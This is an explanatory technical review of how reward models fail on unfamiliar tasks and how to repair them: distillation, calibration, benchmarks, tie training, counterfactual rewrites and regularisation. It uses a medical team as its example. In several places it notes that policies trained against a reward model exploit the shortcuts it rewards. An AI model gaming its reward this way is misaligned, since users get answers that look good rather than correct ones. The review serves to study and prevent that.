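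Le and colleagues also tested two simpler methods. In the naive method, the student learns to reproduce the teacher's predicted probabilities. The confidence-based method adds a term that encourages confident predictions, so that the student copies fewer of the teacher's mistakes. Each method had 12 training runs (six datasets for each of two model families) and 24 tests on other datasets. The first two columns below are counts from the published accuracies.

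| Method | Student beat teacher at home | Student beat teacher on the target | Average shortfall against a model trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 9 of 12 | 22 of 24 | 6.4 points |
| Confidence-based | 7 of 12 | 19 of 24 | 6.3 points |
| SEAM | 2 of 12 | 13 of 24 | 8.1 points |

The naive method does better in these counts than the paper's description of it as fragile suggests. Its students nearly always beat their teachers on the target, by 2.4 points on average. But beating the teacher is a weak test, because the student has several times as many parameters. The last column uses a stronger baseline, a model of the student's size trained on the target dataset's own labels, and all three methods fall well short of it.

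Weak labels explain only a small part of that shortfall. When Le and colleagues trained the large model on the source dataset's original labels, it still fell 5.2 points short on the target. Using the teacher's labels with the naive method added only 1.2 points to this gap. Even a team with good human labels should therefore expect a loss of around 5 points when it moves between datasets as different as these. Le and colleagues' own method, which keeps the student's hidden representations close to their pretrained values, still left one student 2.6 points below its teacher on a new dataset.

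Net transfer makes sense as a score when the model has to handle both chat and patients' questions. If a team will use the model only on patients' questions, lost accuracy on chat doesn't matter, and the team should choose by accuracy on the target. The two scores can favor different methods. In the HelpSteer3 example, SEAM had the worst net transfer of all the methods but the highest accuracy on Anthropic Helpful, at 62.9%.

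An older score measures the percentage of the gap between the teacher and the fully trained model that the student closes. It needs more caution because a small gap can inflate it. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the fully trained Qwen model was 0.08 points better than the teacher, so a student that scored 1.23 points higher than the teacher closed 1,537.5% of the gap. Small differences between the other scores also mean little, because accuracy varied by up to 0.8 points between repeated training runs.

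### Labelling a sample of the target task

Public datasets can only approximate the target, so the team also needs clinicians to compare pairs of answers to real patients' questions. If a scorer gets 70% of 200 pairs right, the 95% confidence interval is about 6 points either way, and with 1,000 pairs it narrows to about 3 points. Five pairs about the same question provide less information than five pairs about different questions, so clinicians should spend their time on more questions rather than more pairs per question.

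When two scorers judge the same pairs, only the pairs they disagree on affect the difference in their accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 40 of 200 pairs, and the first is right on 26 of those and the second on 14. The first is 6 percentage points more accurate overall, but two equally good scorers would differ by at least that much about 8% of the time.

A second clinician should label part of the sample independently. If the two clinicians agree on only 80% of pairs, a scorer that matches one of them 78% of the time has little room to improve. Without knowing how often the clinicians agree, the team can't tell whether low accuracy is due to a weak scorer or a hard task.

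The team should also check whether the scorer uses the question. LeVine and colleagues randomly replaced, inserted or deleted words in the prompts. Accuracy fell less than they expected even when the prompts were completely random, which suggests that the scorer scored the summaries largely without using the prompts. The team can run a similar check by scoring every pair with another patient's question in place of the real one. If accuracy barely changes, the scorer is rewarding answers that look good whatever the patient asked.

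### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if people prefer the higher-scoring answer about as often as the score gap predicts, for example in 73% of pairs with a gap of 1.0. A team that wants to send uncertain cases to a clinician needs a calibrated model, because an overconfident one will not flag the cases it gets wrong.

To measure calibration, developers sort the pairs into groups by the model's confidence, which is the predicted chance that its preferred answer wins. The expected calibration error is then

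ECE = sum over groups of (share of pairs in the group) × |average confidence − accuracy|.

Suppose a scorer is 90% confident on 60 of 100 pairs and gets 75% of them right. It is 60% confident on the other 40 and gets 55% right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 points, all of it from overconfidence.

In an early test, LeVine and colleagues measured this error under prompt shift and response shift separately, using a 2023 reward model with less than half a billion parameters. The error was 14.5% on English summaries of English texts, 10.8% when they translated only the source texts, 20.0% when they translated only the summaries, and 19.8% when they translated both. Response shift therefore damaged calibration as well as accuracy, while prompt shift did not.

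They then scrambled the summaries by increasing amounts. With light scrambling, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the scorer became overconfident. With heavy scrambling, confidence fell too, and calibration was better than on the original English. A scorer can therefore have a low calibration error and still be nearly useless. For example, one that is 50% confident about every pair and right half the time has an error of zero. Moderate shifts are the dangerous ones, where answers still resemble the training data, as a medical model's replies would for a scorer trained on chat. Current systems may behave differently, so the team should measure the error on its own sample.

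A sample of 200 pairs may be too small to measure calibration error. The standard method groups predictions by confidence into ten ranges between 0% and 100%, but a model's confidence in the answer it prefers out of two is never below 50%, so only five ranges are used. With 200 pairs spread evenly across those five, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 5 percentage points by chance.

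If the scorer is overconfident by a clear margin, the team can divide all its scores by a constant chosen using part of the clinicians' sample. This leaves every ranking unchanged but affects policy training, where halving the scores has the same effect as doubling the penalty weight β.

LeVine and colleagues also tried flagging a pair as unfamiliar when both answers scored low. The AUROC was 0.73 for translated responses and 0.63 for translated prompts, which is too low to rely on. The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the level of scores across prompts, so there is little reason to expect answers to unfamiliar prompts to score low.

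### Choosing among several answers

Pairwise accuracy can overstate how useful a reward model will be for best-of-N sampling, where it has to score the right answer above every other candidate. Suppose the scores of wrong answers all follow the same bell curve, and the score of the right answer follows that curve shifted up just enough to win 70% of pairwise comparisons. If all the scores vary independently, the right answer comes first among four candidates about 47% of the time and among sixteen about 19% of the time, compared with 25% and 6% for guessing.

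Recent measurements come close to this calculation. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) contains 1,097 test cases built from chat, writing, reasoning and safety prompts. For each case, language models wrote four answers in clearly different styles, varying in formality, conciseness, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote a separate prompt to suit each answer. In one case, the question is what armed robbery is. A terse, formal answer is matched with a request from someone preparing legal documents, and a long, casual one with a request to explain the crime to teenagers at a safety workshop. Every prompt also has two paraphrases, to test whether the scorer ranks the answers in the same order when the wording changes.

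Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations with 7 to 685 billion parameters, all based on models from 2025 or earlier. Different models achieved the best pairwise accuracy (69.97%) and the best four-way accuracy (49.27%).

| Scorer | Parameters | Pairwise accuracy | Right answer first of four | Same order for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (explicit) | 8 billion | 69.97% | 49.16% | 57.95% |
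| Qwen3, ranking all four answers | 235 billion | 69.77% | 49.27% | 16.34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four answers | 685 billion | 67.83% | 46.75% | 10.08% |
| Qwen2.5, chance of answering "yes, good" | 7 billion | 66.81% | 43.82% | 34.58% |
| Qwen3, giving grades from 1 to 10 | 235 billion | 58.08% | 34.61% | 40.01% |
| Any scorer that ignores the prompt | – | 50% | 25% | 100% |

The last row follows from the test's design. Each of the four answers is correct for one of the four prompts, so always favoring long or formal answers helps a scorer exactly as often as it hurts. Few tests rule out shortcuts based on the answers alone so well. The row also shows that stability is useless without accuracy, because a scorer that ignores the prompt is perfectly stable.

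The scoring exaggerates the weakness of the generative models. Pairwise accuracy counts a tie as an error, and whole-number grades produce many ties, so the graders' low figures don't mean that they often preferred the wrong answer. For the models that rank all four answers at once, Zhou and Li shuffled the answers before each ranking, so some of the changes in order may come from the shuffling rather than the paraphrase. The stability measure is also strict, since it counts even a swap of the third and fourth answers as a failure. Still, a generative scorer whose ranking depends on the order of presentation is just as hard to use as one whose ranking depends on the wording, and larger models did not fix the problem.

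A scorer with higher pairwise accuracy can be worse at picking the best of several answers. Le and colleagues had their Llama students choose among four answers to each UltraFeedback prompt. The naive student trained on HelpSteer3 had lower pairwise accuracy than the one trained on Anthropic Helpful (69.6% against 70.3%), but it picked the best answer slightly more often (45.2% against 44.2%). The student trained on UltraFeedback itself picked the best answer 53.6% of the time. The differences between the first two students are small, but they show why a team should measure selection directly.

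Having clinicians grade every candidate answer is more informative than counting how often the scorer ranks the best one first, which is too harsh a test when several candidates are nearly as good. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight sampled answers to each question average 3.2 out of 5, the best of the eight averages 4.4, and the scorer's choice averages 3.8. The scorer then captures half of the possible improvement over a random pick. Fifty questions with eight answers each need 400 grades, which a small group of clinicians could provide.

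### Whether style and personal taste stand in for a new task

RMGAP tests whether a reward model can recognise which style of answer a prompt calls for, which is narrower than performance on a new task. All four answers to a prompt are meant to be good, and Zhou and Li checked that the mathematics and code were correct. A reward model could therefore do well on RMGAP and still give a high score to medical advice that fails to treat fever in a baby under three months as an emergency. A model that judges medical content accurately could also do badly on RMGAP because it scores thorough answers higher. Language models wrote both the prompts and the answers, and the benchmark has no human accuracy for comparison, so nobody knows how far above 49% a careful reader would score.

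The test is more useful for ruling a scorer out. Patients differ in how much they know, so a scorer that cannot distinguish requests for plain explanations from requests for technical ones will serve some of them badly. Two of the 24 configurations, RM-Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B when prompted to rank all four answers, were no better than a scorer that ignores the prompt.

*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests reward models on individual users' preferences. It has 2,830 questions, each from a different user and paired with a list of what that user wanted from an answer. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote one answer that met the list and another that deliberately avoided it. Human raters scored how well the answers met the user's wishes, giving the first kind about 4.9 out of 5 and the second about 1.5.

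The best scorer, again Gemini 3 Flash, chose correctly for 72% to 76% of the questions, depending on the subject. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 67% to 74%, GPT-5.1 65% to 71%, and explicit reward models of 1 to 20 billion parameters 49% to 75%. Ma and colleagues interpret this as a failure to model personal preferences, but in the main test the scorers' input included neither the user's history nor the list, so it gave no indication of what the person wanted. The scorers could beat chance only because the preferred answers were also better in general. Human raters scored those answers about half a point higher for helpfulness, even though Ma and colleagues designed the pairs to differ only in personal fit. Gemini may also have had an advantage in judging answers it had generated.

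In a second experiment, which is more relevant to a team with a new task, Ma and colleagues added the user's earlier questions to the reward model's input, and accuracy fell. When a separate model first turned those questions into a list of the user's likely preferences, accuracy recovered and often rose above its original level. General reward models have not learned to use raw background material, so a team that plans to add patients' records to the prompt should test the reward model with the records included in the same form.

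### Whether benchmark scores predict policy quality

All these tests depend on the assumption that a reward model that scores better will produce a better policy, and the evidence for this is weak. Zhou and Li did not train any policies, and they cite earlier work in which gains on reward-model benchmarks did not reliably produce better policies. Ma and colleagues say that earlier attempts to show this link, including the one in RewardBench 2 (a general 2025 benchmark for reward models), relied on indirect measures such as results on other question-answering datasets or a judge without criteria suited to the task.

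To test the link more directly, Ma and colleagues ranked six explicit reward models by accuracy on their benchmark. They used each one for best-of-16 sampling and, separately, to train a policy with PPO. The policy was Qwen2.5 with only 0.5 billion parameters. A larger Qwen model judged its answers against each user's list of wishes, and its choices between two answers almost always matched human ratings. They then compared the reward models' accuracy ranking with their ranking by these results.

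| Benchmark | Rank correlation with best-of-16 results | Rank correlation with PPO results |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized RewardBench | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Personal preferences from PRISM | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Personal preferences from Chatbot Arena | 0.09 | 0.03 |

A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. Six models are too few for these figures to support Ma and colleagues' claim that their benchmark faithfully predicts policy quality. Two random rankings of six items would have a correlation of at least 0.26 about a third of the time, and at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time. Ma and colleagues point out that each accuracy rests on roughly a thousand pairs, which makes the individual accuracies precise but does not add any reward models to the comparison. The comparison also favored their benchmark over the other two, because the policies answered that benchmark's questions and the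 judge used its lists of wishes.

A team can therefore use a public benchmark to discard poor reward models, but not to choose among good ones. The clinicians' grades for best-of-N selection are closer to the intended use. A team that plans to train a policy should also repeat the test on the policy's latest answers during training.

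## Building preference data that does not reward shortcuts

A shortcut lowers the training loss only because the preference pairs reward it, so the pairs are a natural place to start repairs. A team can broaden its sources, balance the shortcuts it knows about, add rewritten answers that differ in one respect, add ties, and reweight the pairs. It makes sense to try these in order, because the later ones need more computing or more knowledge of what makes an answer good. None of them corrects a preference shift, which needs labels from different people.

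### Broadening the sources

Public forums are a cheap source of preferences because their users vote on replies. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) drew two replies to each post and treated the one with more net votes as preferred. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each of several sources and measured its accuracy on general benchmarks.

| Training source | Chatbot Arena votes | RMB (helpfulness and harmlessness) | RM-Bench (chat, code, mathematics, safety) |
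|---|---|---|---|
| Quora | 60.2% | 66.1% | 60.9% |
| Reddit | 55.1% | 59.5% | 60.7% |
| Stack Exchange | 62.8% | 76.7% | 72.5% |
| Stack Exchange, mathematics only | 62.9% | 75.0% | 75.0% |

The choice of forum mattered more than the range of topics. Votes from a mathematics board predicted general chat preferences as well as votes from all of Stack Exchange did. A team should therefore compare candidate sources on its own target sample before pooling them.

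The WorldPM project then trained models of 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on 15 million Stack Exchange pairs. On tests with planted errors or off-topic answers, the loss fell steadily with more data at every model size. On questions with a known right answer, the larger models improved on more of the tests than the smaller ones. On tests of human or AI preferences, there was no trend. Wang, Lin and colleagues think this is partly because some of these tests favour long or elaborate answers, while their models became more neutral about style during training. Whatever the reason, scale alone is unlikely to teach a reward model how much detail a patient wants.

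Broad pretraining also helped when the team had little data of its own. Fine-tuning from WorldPM improved results by more than 5% on many subtasks, and by more than 10% on some when preference data were limited. The smallest dataset they tried had 7,000 pairs, still more than four times as many as MedArena collected from clinicians.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) put more work into checking the pairs in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They pooled 40 million public pairs from over 40 sources and kept 26 million. In the first stage, which covered about a million pairs, annotators checked some labels using search engines and code execution. Language models then labelled further pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. Over eight rounds, the researchers searched for new pairs like those the current scorer got wrong. They fetched up to eight for each mistake, but only one for a correct prediction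 made with 90% confidence. In the second stage, two scorers from the first stage guided the selection of the remaining pairs without human help.

An 8-billion-parameter model trained on these data with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss averaged 79.3% on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open model in the comparison, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. On pairs where one answer is objectively correct, the new model scored 75.1% and the earlier one scored 64.4%.

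The gains were uneven. On RewardBench, an older general benchmark, the new model scored 93.7%, below the 70-billion-parameter model's 95.1%. A 32-billion-parameter generative judge was slightly ahead of the new model on RM-Bench. Careful curation at this scale reduces shortcuts but doesn't remove them. A model from the Skywork series failed about half of Zhou and Li's style-matching cases. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites work that found persistent biases, including length and sycophancy, across five reward models, among them the Skywork-Reward-V2 series.

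### Balancing known shortcuts

In open preference datasets, the longer answer wins 56% to 63% of the time. If it wins 700 of a team's 1,000 pairs, the team can keep all 300 pairs in which the shorter answer won and a random 300 of the other 700, or it can keep every pair and count those 300 about 2.3 times each. Either way, length alone no longer predicts which answer wins. Each further shortcut makes balancing harder, since five yes-or-no features require pairs for all 32 combinations.

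Balancing the average length is not always enough. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, analysed a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, some relevant to quality and others spurious. They found two routes by which a spurious feature gains weight. In mean bias, preferred answers have more of the feature on average. In correlation leakage, the feature varies along with quality. Write q for the preferred answer's lead in quality and ℓ for its lead in length. With one feature of each kind and small score gaps, their solution reduces to

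length weight ∝ mean(ℓ) · mean(q²) − mean(q) · mean(qℓ).

Suppose half the pairs are clear, with a quality lead of 1.5 and a preferred answer one unit longer. The other half are close, with a quality lead of 0.5 and a preferred answer one unit shorter. The average length lead is zero, but the formula gives 0 · 1.25 − 1 · 0.5 = −0.5, so the scorer learns to penalise length. A scorer that uses only quality has score gaps of 1.5 and 0.5 and an average Bradley–Terry loss of 0.34. Subtracting half a point per unit of length makes both gaps 1.0 and lowers the average loss to 0.31, because the loss falls more on the close pairs than it rises on the clear ones.

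A team with both ratings and votes can prevent this by balancing length separately among clear pairs and close pairs. The problem also would not arise if voters chose the worse answer exactly as often as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts (18% of the time at a gap of 1.5 and 38% at 0.5), because the two terms would cancel and length would get no weight. Real voters are unlikely to match the formula so closely, and length may sway them directly.

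Moya and colleagues also split the error in use into two parts. One comes from limited data and shrinks as the dataset grows. The other comes from the weight on the shortcut and stays the same however many pairs the team collects from the same source. The steady gains on planted errors in WorldPM seem to conflict with this, but the proof keeps the features fixed, whereas a large network may learn better features for quality as it sees more data.

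### Rewriting one attribute at a time

Balancing can only use answers that people have already compared, and in those answers accuracy, length and tone tend to change together. A counterfactual pair separates them by changing one thing in an answer while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, automated this in a method called Crome. For a question about a baby's fever, it would work as follows:

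1. A language model lists the attributes that should decide quality, such as accuracy, relevance and a warning about babies under three months.
2. The language model rewrites an answer to make one attribute better or worse. For instance, it removes the warning from a good answer, and the original becomes the preferred half of a new pair. It can also add a missing warning to a poor answer, in which case the rewrite is preferred.
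3. The developers set two answers about fever against an unrelated question, say about a coronary stent, and label the pair as a tie.
4. A reward model trained on the original data scores the new pairs. The developers keep those it gets wrong or is unsure about.
5. They train the final reward model on the original and new pairs together.

Crome needs a list of good attributes but no list of shortcuts. Removing a warning from an answer also shortens it, so the pairs from step 2 could teach the scorer to prefer longer answers. Step 3 reuses the same two answers in a context where the warning is irrelevant, without favoring the longer one.

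Srivastava and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to list attributes and rewrite answers. They compared Crome with plain training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds answers taken from other prompts. These are the RewardBench results for an explicit reward model built on Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters:

| Training data | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
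|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| With RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| With Crome | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of Crome's lead over RRM came from safety. On ordinary chat, Crome was 0.3 to 1.5 points below plain training in all six combinations of base model and design. On Chat-Hard, which contains subtly flawed answers, it trailed RRM in three of the six. But in best-of-32 sampling, GPT-4 preferred Crome's choice 45% of the time and the plain model's 22%, with ties for the rest.

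The evidence for Crome's robustness is weaker than its headline accuracy suggests. Srivastava and colleagues applied 23 changes that should not affect quality, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. A version of Crome that compares two answers directly was more accurate than the alternatives on 21 of the 23 changes. But its accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to the unchanged text, compared with 21.5% for RRM, so much of its advantage on altered text came from already being more accurate on the unchanged text.

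The choice of language model matters too. When Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) replaced Gemini, the same version's lead over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 to 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues take the remaining lead as a sign that Crome's strength lies in its method and not only in the language model's knowledge. That is plausible, but the lead still fell by about half. In medicine, if the language model leaves "asks for the baby's age" off its list, no rewrite will vary whether the answer asks for it. Clinicians should therefore check the list, which takes far less time than checking thousands of pairs.

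### Why ties reduce a shortcut

A tie is a pair of equally good answers. Training treats each answer as preferred half the time, so for a score gap g,

tie loss = −½ ln σ(g) − ½ ln σ(−g).

| Score gap | Tie loss | Increase in loss per extra point of gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 1.55 | 0.45 |

The loss on a tied pair is lowest when the two answers get equal scores. If one answer scores a point higher only because it is longer, the loss is 0.81 instead of 0.69, and training reduces the weight on length. The tie doesn't directly affect the weight on quality, because the answers don't differ in quality. Including each tie twice with opposite labels gives the same loss, so no special software is necessary.

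Adding ties weakens a shortcut but does not remove it. The length-only scorer in the earlier example gives the longer answer a lead of 0.85 because longer answers win 70% of ordinary pairs. Adding one tie between answers of unequal length for every ordinary pair lowers the longer answer's average share of wins to 60% and the best lead to 0.41. With three such ties per ordinary pair, the share is 55% and the best lead is 0.20.

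Moya and colleagues proved for models with fixed features that ties can reduce the weight on spurious features without weakening what the model learns about quality. In their experiments with language models, ties reduced reliance on shortcuts without lowering accuracy on data like the training data.

Tie training depends on the tied answers being equally good. A reply in the discussion of *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a 2026 post about the work, acknowledges that ties cannot make a model's judgement better than the judgement used to create them. If a clinician spends ten seconds on each pair, two answers may look equal even though one contains a wrong dose, and the tie then teaches the scorer to ignore the error.

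Developers can also generate ties, but each method has its own risk. Paraphrasing an answer can accidentally change its content. Crome's use of unrelated questions avoids rewriting and gave the best RewardBench average of the methods Srivastava and colleagues tried. Rewriting the rejected answer to match the preferred one's content did best on the altered text. But unrelated questions can produce false ties, since an off-topic reply that recommends a dangerous dose is worse than a harmless off-topic reply. Training on such ties also weakens the check that swaps in another patient's question, because the scorer has already been trained on that kind of swap.

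### Choosing ties under a budget

Clinicians' time limits how many ties a team can check, and some ties change the scorer much more than others. A tie has no effect if the scorer already gives both answers the same score. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways to choose which ties to check. One estimates each tie's influence on the shortcut, which requires the gradient for every tie and the curvature of the training loss. The other scores each tie's two answers with a model trained on the ordinary pairs and picks the ties with the largest score gaps.

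The less demanding rule worked about as well as the more demanding one. In one test, a language model with 1 billion parameters chose between invented hotels. Quality depended mainly on price, distance and star rating, while seven other details, such as the age of the building, predicted the better hotel in training and the worse one in the test. Accuracy was 92.1% with 500 ties selected by score gap, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ties. Selecting 300 ties by score gap also worked better than using 750 random ones. In a second test, safe answers usually had more emojis in training and fewer in the test. Accuracy was 68.4% with 500 selected ties and 59.3% with 500 random ones.

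These conditions are favourable for ties because the researchers knew the shortcuts, could change them without affecting quality, and reversed them completely in the test. In real data, a large score gap on a supposed tie may mean that one answer is better. Choosing ties by score gap would then select the worst labelling mistakes, so clinicians should check the chosen ties before training. *Selective Tie Learning* leaves open how to build reliable ties and how many to use.

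### Reweighting pairs by their influence

A team can also keep its dataset and change how much each preference pair counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet did this for a 9-billion-parameter reward model built on Gemma 2 and trained on 74,508 public pairs. They used RM-Bench, which presents correct and incorrect answers in three styles, from short plain text to long formatted text. The correct answer has the more elaborate style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the incorrect answer in Normal ones, and the less elaborate style in Hard ones.

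To measure influence, they sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the training data well. They then looked at how the loss on each training pair varied with the loss on each group of benchmark comparisons:

influence of a pair on a group = −covariance(loss on the group, loss on the pair − average training loss).

If versions of the model that do well on a pair also tend to do well on Hard comparisons, the influence is negative, and giving that pair more weight should lower the Hard loss. Wang, Donoway and Murfet looked for weights that would raise the loss on Easy comparisons and lower it on the other two groups, then retrained the model. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for those pairs they swapped the labels so that the model trained on the opposite of the recorded preference.

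| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Targeting the three groups | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Targeting each group in five subjects | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

Targeting the three groups raised Hard accuracy by 14.2 points, but Easy accuracy fell by nearly as much. The scorer relied less on style without becoming more accurate overall. This can still be worthwhile before policy training, because that training tends to exploit any style the scorer rewards.

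The average also hid a serious failure on safe requests that a model should answer, where Easy accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang, Donoway and Murfet traced much of this fall to 2,112 training pairs in which a full answer was preferred to a short refusal. The method had cut these pairs' average weight to 0.27, although length coincided with real quality in them. Resetting their weights to 1 reduced the fall from 44 points to 13 and left the Hard gain intact. Setting separate targets for five subjects nearly removed the fall but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. A simpler scheme that weighted pairs by length alone did far worse than either.

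The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the targets and to measure success, and they consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings, so neither is a held-out test. A team would likewise have to keep part of its clinicians' sample out of the weighting for testing. Estimating the influences took about 2,000 hours on Nvidia B200 processors. The weights can be reused on related models. They raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on a smaller Gemma 2 model and 13.6 on a larger one, but by only 2.8 on Llama 3.1.

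### How a repair can go wrong

**A shortcut that nobody targets can persist.** Ties that differ only in length do not directly discourage a preference for bullet points. Even a benchmark that varies two shortcuts may lead to a correction for only one. RM-Bench varies both length and formatting, but among training pairs of similar length, the weights for the three groups had almost no relation to formatting. Crome's unrelated questions address more shortcuts because the answers differ in many ways at once, though only in ways that occur in the team's data.

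**Wrongly listing a feature as a shortcut teaches the reward model to ignore useful information.** For example, warnings make medical answers longer. If a team creates ties by shortening answers and the cuts remove warnings, it trains the reward model to treat answers without warnings as equally good. Before the team uses these ties, clinicians should read a sample and say which answer in each pair they would rather give a patient. If they consistently choose the longer one, the pairs shouldn't be labeled as ties.

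**Synthetic edits leave traces.** Verhoeven and colleagues found that reward models can pick up the style of the language model that wrote an answer, and here one language model writes all the rewrites. Suppose 80% of the rewrites that survive filtering are improvements. A reward model could then do well on the new pairs by scoring any rewritten text 1.39 higher, whatever its content. Crome limits this risk by making some answers better and others worse, but its filter can upset the balance, so the team should count both kinds after filtering. The team can also have the language model rewrite both answers in a pair, so that both carry the traces. To check for the problem, clinicians can pick out rewrites that left the content unchanged. If the reward model consistently rates these above the originals, it has learned to favour the language model's style.

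## Training and using a reward model so that it holds up

A reward model trained on better preference pairs learns fewer shortcuts, but two other sources of error remain. Fine-tuning can damage the general knowledge from pretraining that the reward model needs on unfamiliar tasks. When the reward model is later used for best-of-N sampling or policy training, these methods favor answers that the reward model overrates.

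### Keeping the language head

To make an explicit reward model, developers usually replace a language model's output layer (the language head, which predicts the next token) with a reward head that has random weights. Early training then adjusts the hidden representations to suit a head that doesn't yet measure quality, which can distort what the network learned in pretraining. Freezing the representations prevents this distortion but can lower accuracy. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) trained only a new head on a frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. It correctly ranked 63.8% of unseen pairs from the training source, compared with 72.1% when they fine-tuned the network as well.

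Their remedy, hidden-state regularisation, keeps the language head and trains it alongside the reward head. Both heads read the same hidden representations, and training minimises

loss = (1 − w) · preference loss + w · text-generation loss.

The weight w sets the balance. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss is −ln σ(c · ln π(preferred)), where π(preferred) is the probability that the language head gives to the preferred answer and c is a constant. This loss falls as that probability rises. It discourages the network from keeping little more than an answer's length in its hidden representations, because such a network would predict the next word badly.

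| Training pairs | Method | Training source | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400,000 | Ordinary training | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% |
| 400,000 | Three reward models combined | 72.8% | 76.8% | 73.7% |
| 400,000 | Hidden-state regularisation | 73.2% | 79.8% | 73.4% |
| 40,000 | Ordinary training | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| 40,000 | Three reward models combined | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
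| 40,000 | Hidden-state regularisation | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

Most of the benefit appears in the last two columns, which are datasets with unfamiliar prompts and answers. The regularised model trained on 40,000 pairs beat an ordinary model trained on 400,000 on both datasets. Combining three reward models was slightly better in one case, MT-Bench with 400,000 pairs, but it requires training all three.

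Yang and colleagues derive the extra loss from the idea of training a reward model against a policy that tries to exploit it. In practice, they let the two heads learn separately, which the derivation does not cover, so the support for the method comes from its results.

Another group, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), repeated some of those results in *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling*. They trained the same kind of model and got RewardBench averages of 73.0% with 40,000 pairs and 73.2% with 400,000, compared with the original 69.5% and 71.5%. They then added a second regulariser, which scores unfinished answers and keeps the score steady from one token to the next where the next token was predictable. This raised the averages to 75.8% and 75.7%. With 40,000 pairs, the two runs of the original method differ by 3.5 points, more than the 2.8 points the new regulariser added.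 A difference of two or three points is therefore too small a basis for choosing between such methods.

### Anchoring the representations

Representation anchoring, the method that Le and colleagues proposed for their weak-to-strong experiments, restricts the hidden representations directly. It keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained model during training and penalises the reward model for moving away from it:

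loss = preference loss + λ · [D(A) + D(B)].

A and B are the two answers in a pair. D(y) is the squared difference between the trained and frozen models' hidden representations in the last layer, averaged over the tokens of answer y (excluding the prompt) and over the numbers in each representation. In one measured run, the frozen copy added about 14% to training time and almost nothing to peak memory. Developers discard the frozen copy after training, so it adds no overhead to scoring.

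Le and colleagues report that anchoring was best or tied in 41 of 60 comparisons with three other methods. The clearest success was a Llama student trained on UltraFeedback and tested on Anthropic Helpful. It beat its teacher by 4.41 points with anchoring, compared with 0.60 points with the naive method. With anchoring, the student's accuracy was 66.6%, even higher than the 64.7% of a model of the same size trained on UltraFeedback's original labels.

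The count of 41 overstates the benefit on new tasks. The 60 comparisons consist of 12 gains on the training source, 24 gains on a target and 24 net transfers. Anchored students never fell below their teachers on the source, so their net transfer always equals their gain on the target, and many successes count twice. By accuracy alone, anchoring was best in 9.5 of 12 cases on the source (with ties shared) but in only 11 of 24 on other datasets. Its students fell 5.5 points short of a model trained on the target, compared with 6.4 for the naive method. Nearly all of that 5.5-point gap also appears when the large model learns from the source's original labels without anchoring. Anchoring therefore removed most of the harm from the teacher's weak labels but little of the harm from the change of dataset. The experiments do not show whether it would help a reward model trained on human labels.

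In one case, a Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did worse than the teacher on Anthropic Helpful, with an accuracy of 56.8% against 59.4% (a net transfer of −2.61). Neither stronger anchoring nor anchoring other layers fixed this. The large model trained on HelpSteer3's original labels also did worse than the teacher, at 58.4%, while SEAM, which relabels the same pairs, reached 67.6%. This suggests that HelpSteer3's labels favour answers that Anthropic Helpful's voters liked less, a preference shift that no restriction on the representations can correct.

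Cheaper precautions bring part of the benefit. The table shows gains over the teacher, in points, for Llama students trained on HelpSteer3.

| Method | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1.71 | 1.46 | 4.80 |
| Half as large a set of added weights (LoRA) | 1.49 | 2.86 | 6.14 |
| Moving the weights partway back to their pretrained values | 1.38 | 4.12 | 5.32 |
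| Stopping early, using validation pairs from the source | 2.47 | 3.80 | 6.26 |
| Penalising changes in the weights | 2.69 | 4.16 | 9.03 |
| Representation anchoring | 3.57 | 8.19 | 7.93 |

Early stopping adds no overhead and achieved about two fifths of anchoring's average improvement on the two new datasets. The comparison slightly favours anchoring, because Le and colleagues chose λ, the anchor's strength, in the same setting. They tried 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001, and the smallest worked best, so a weaker anchor might work better.

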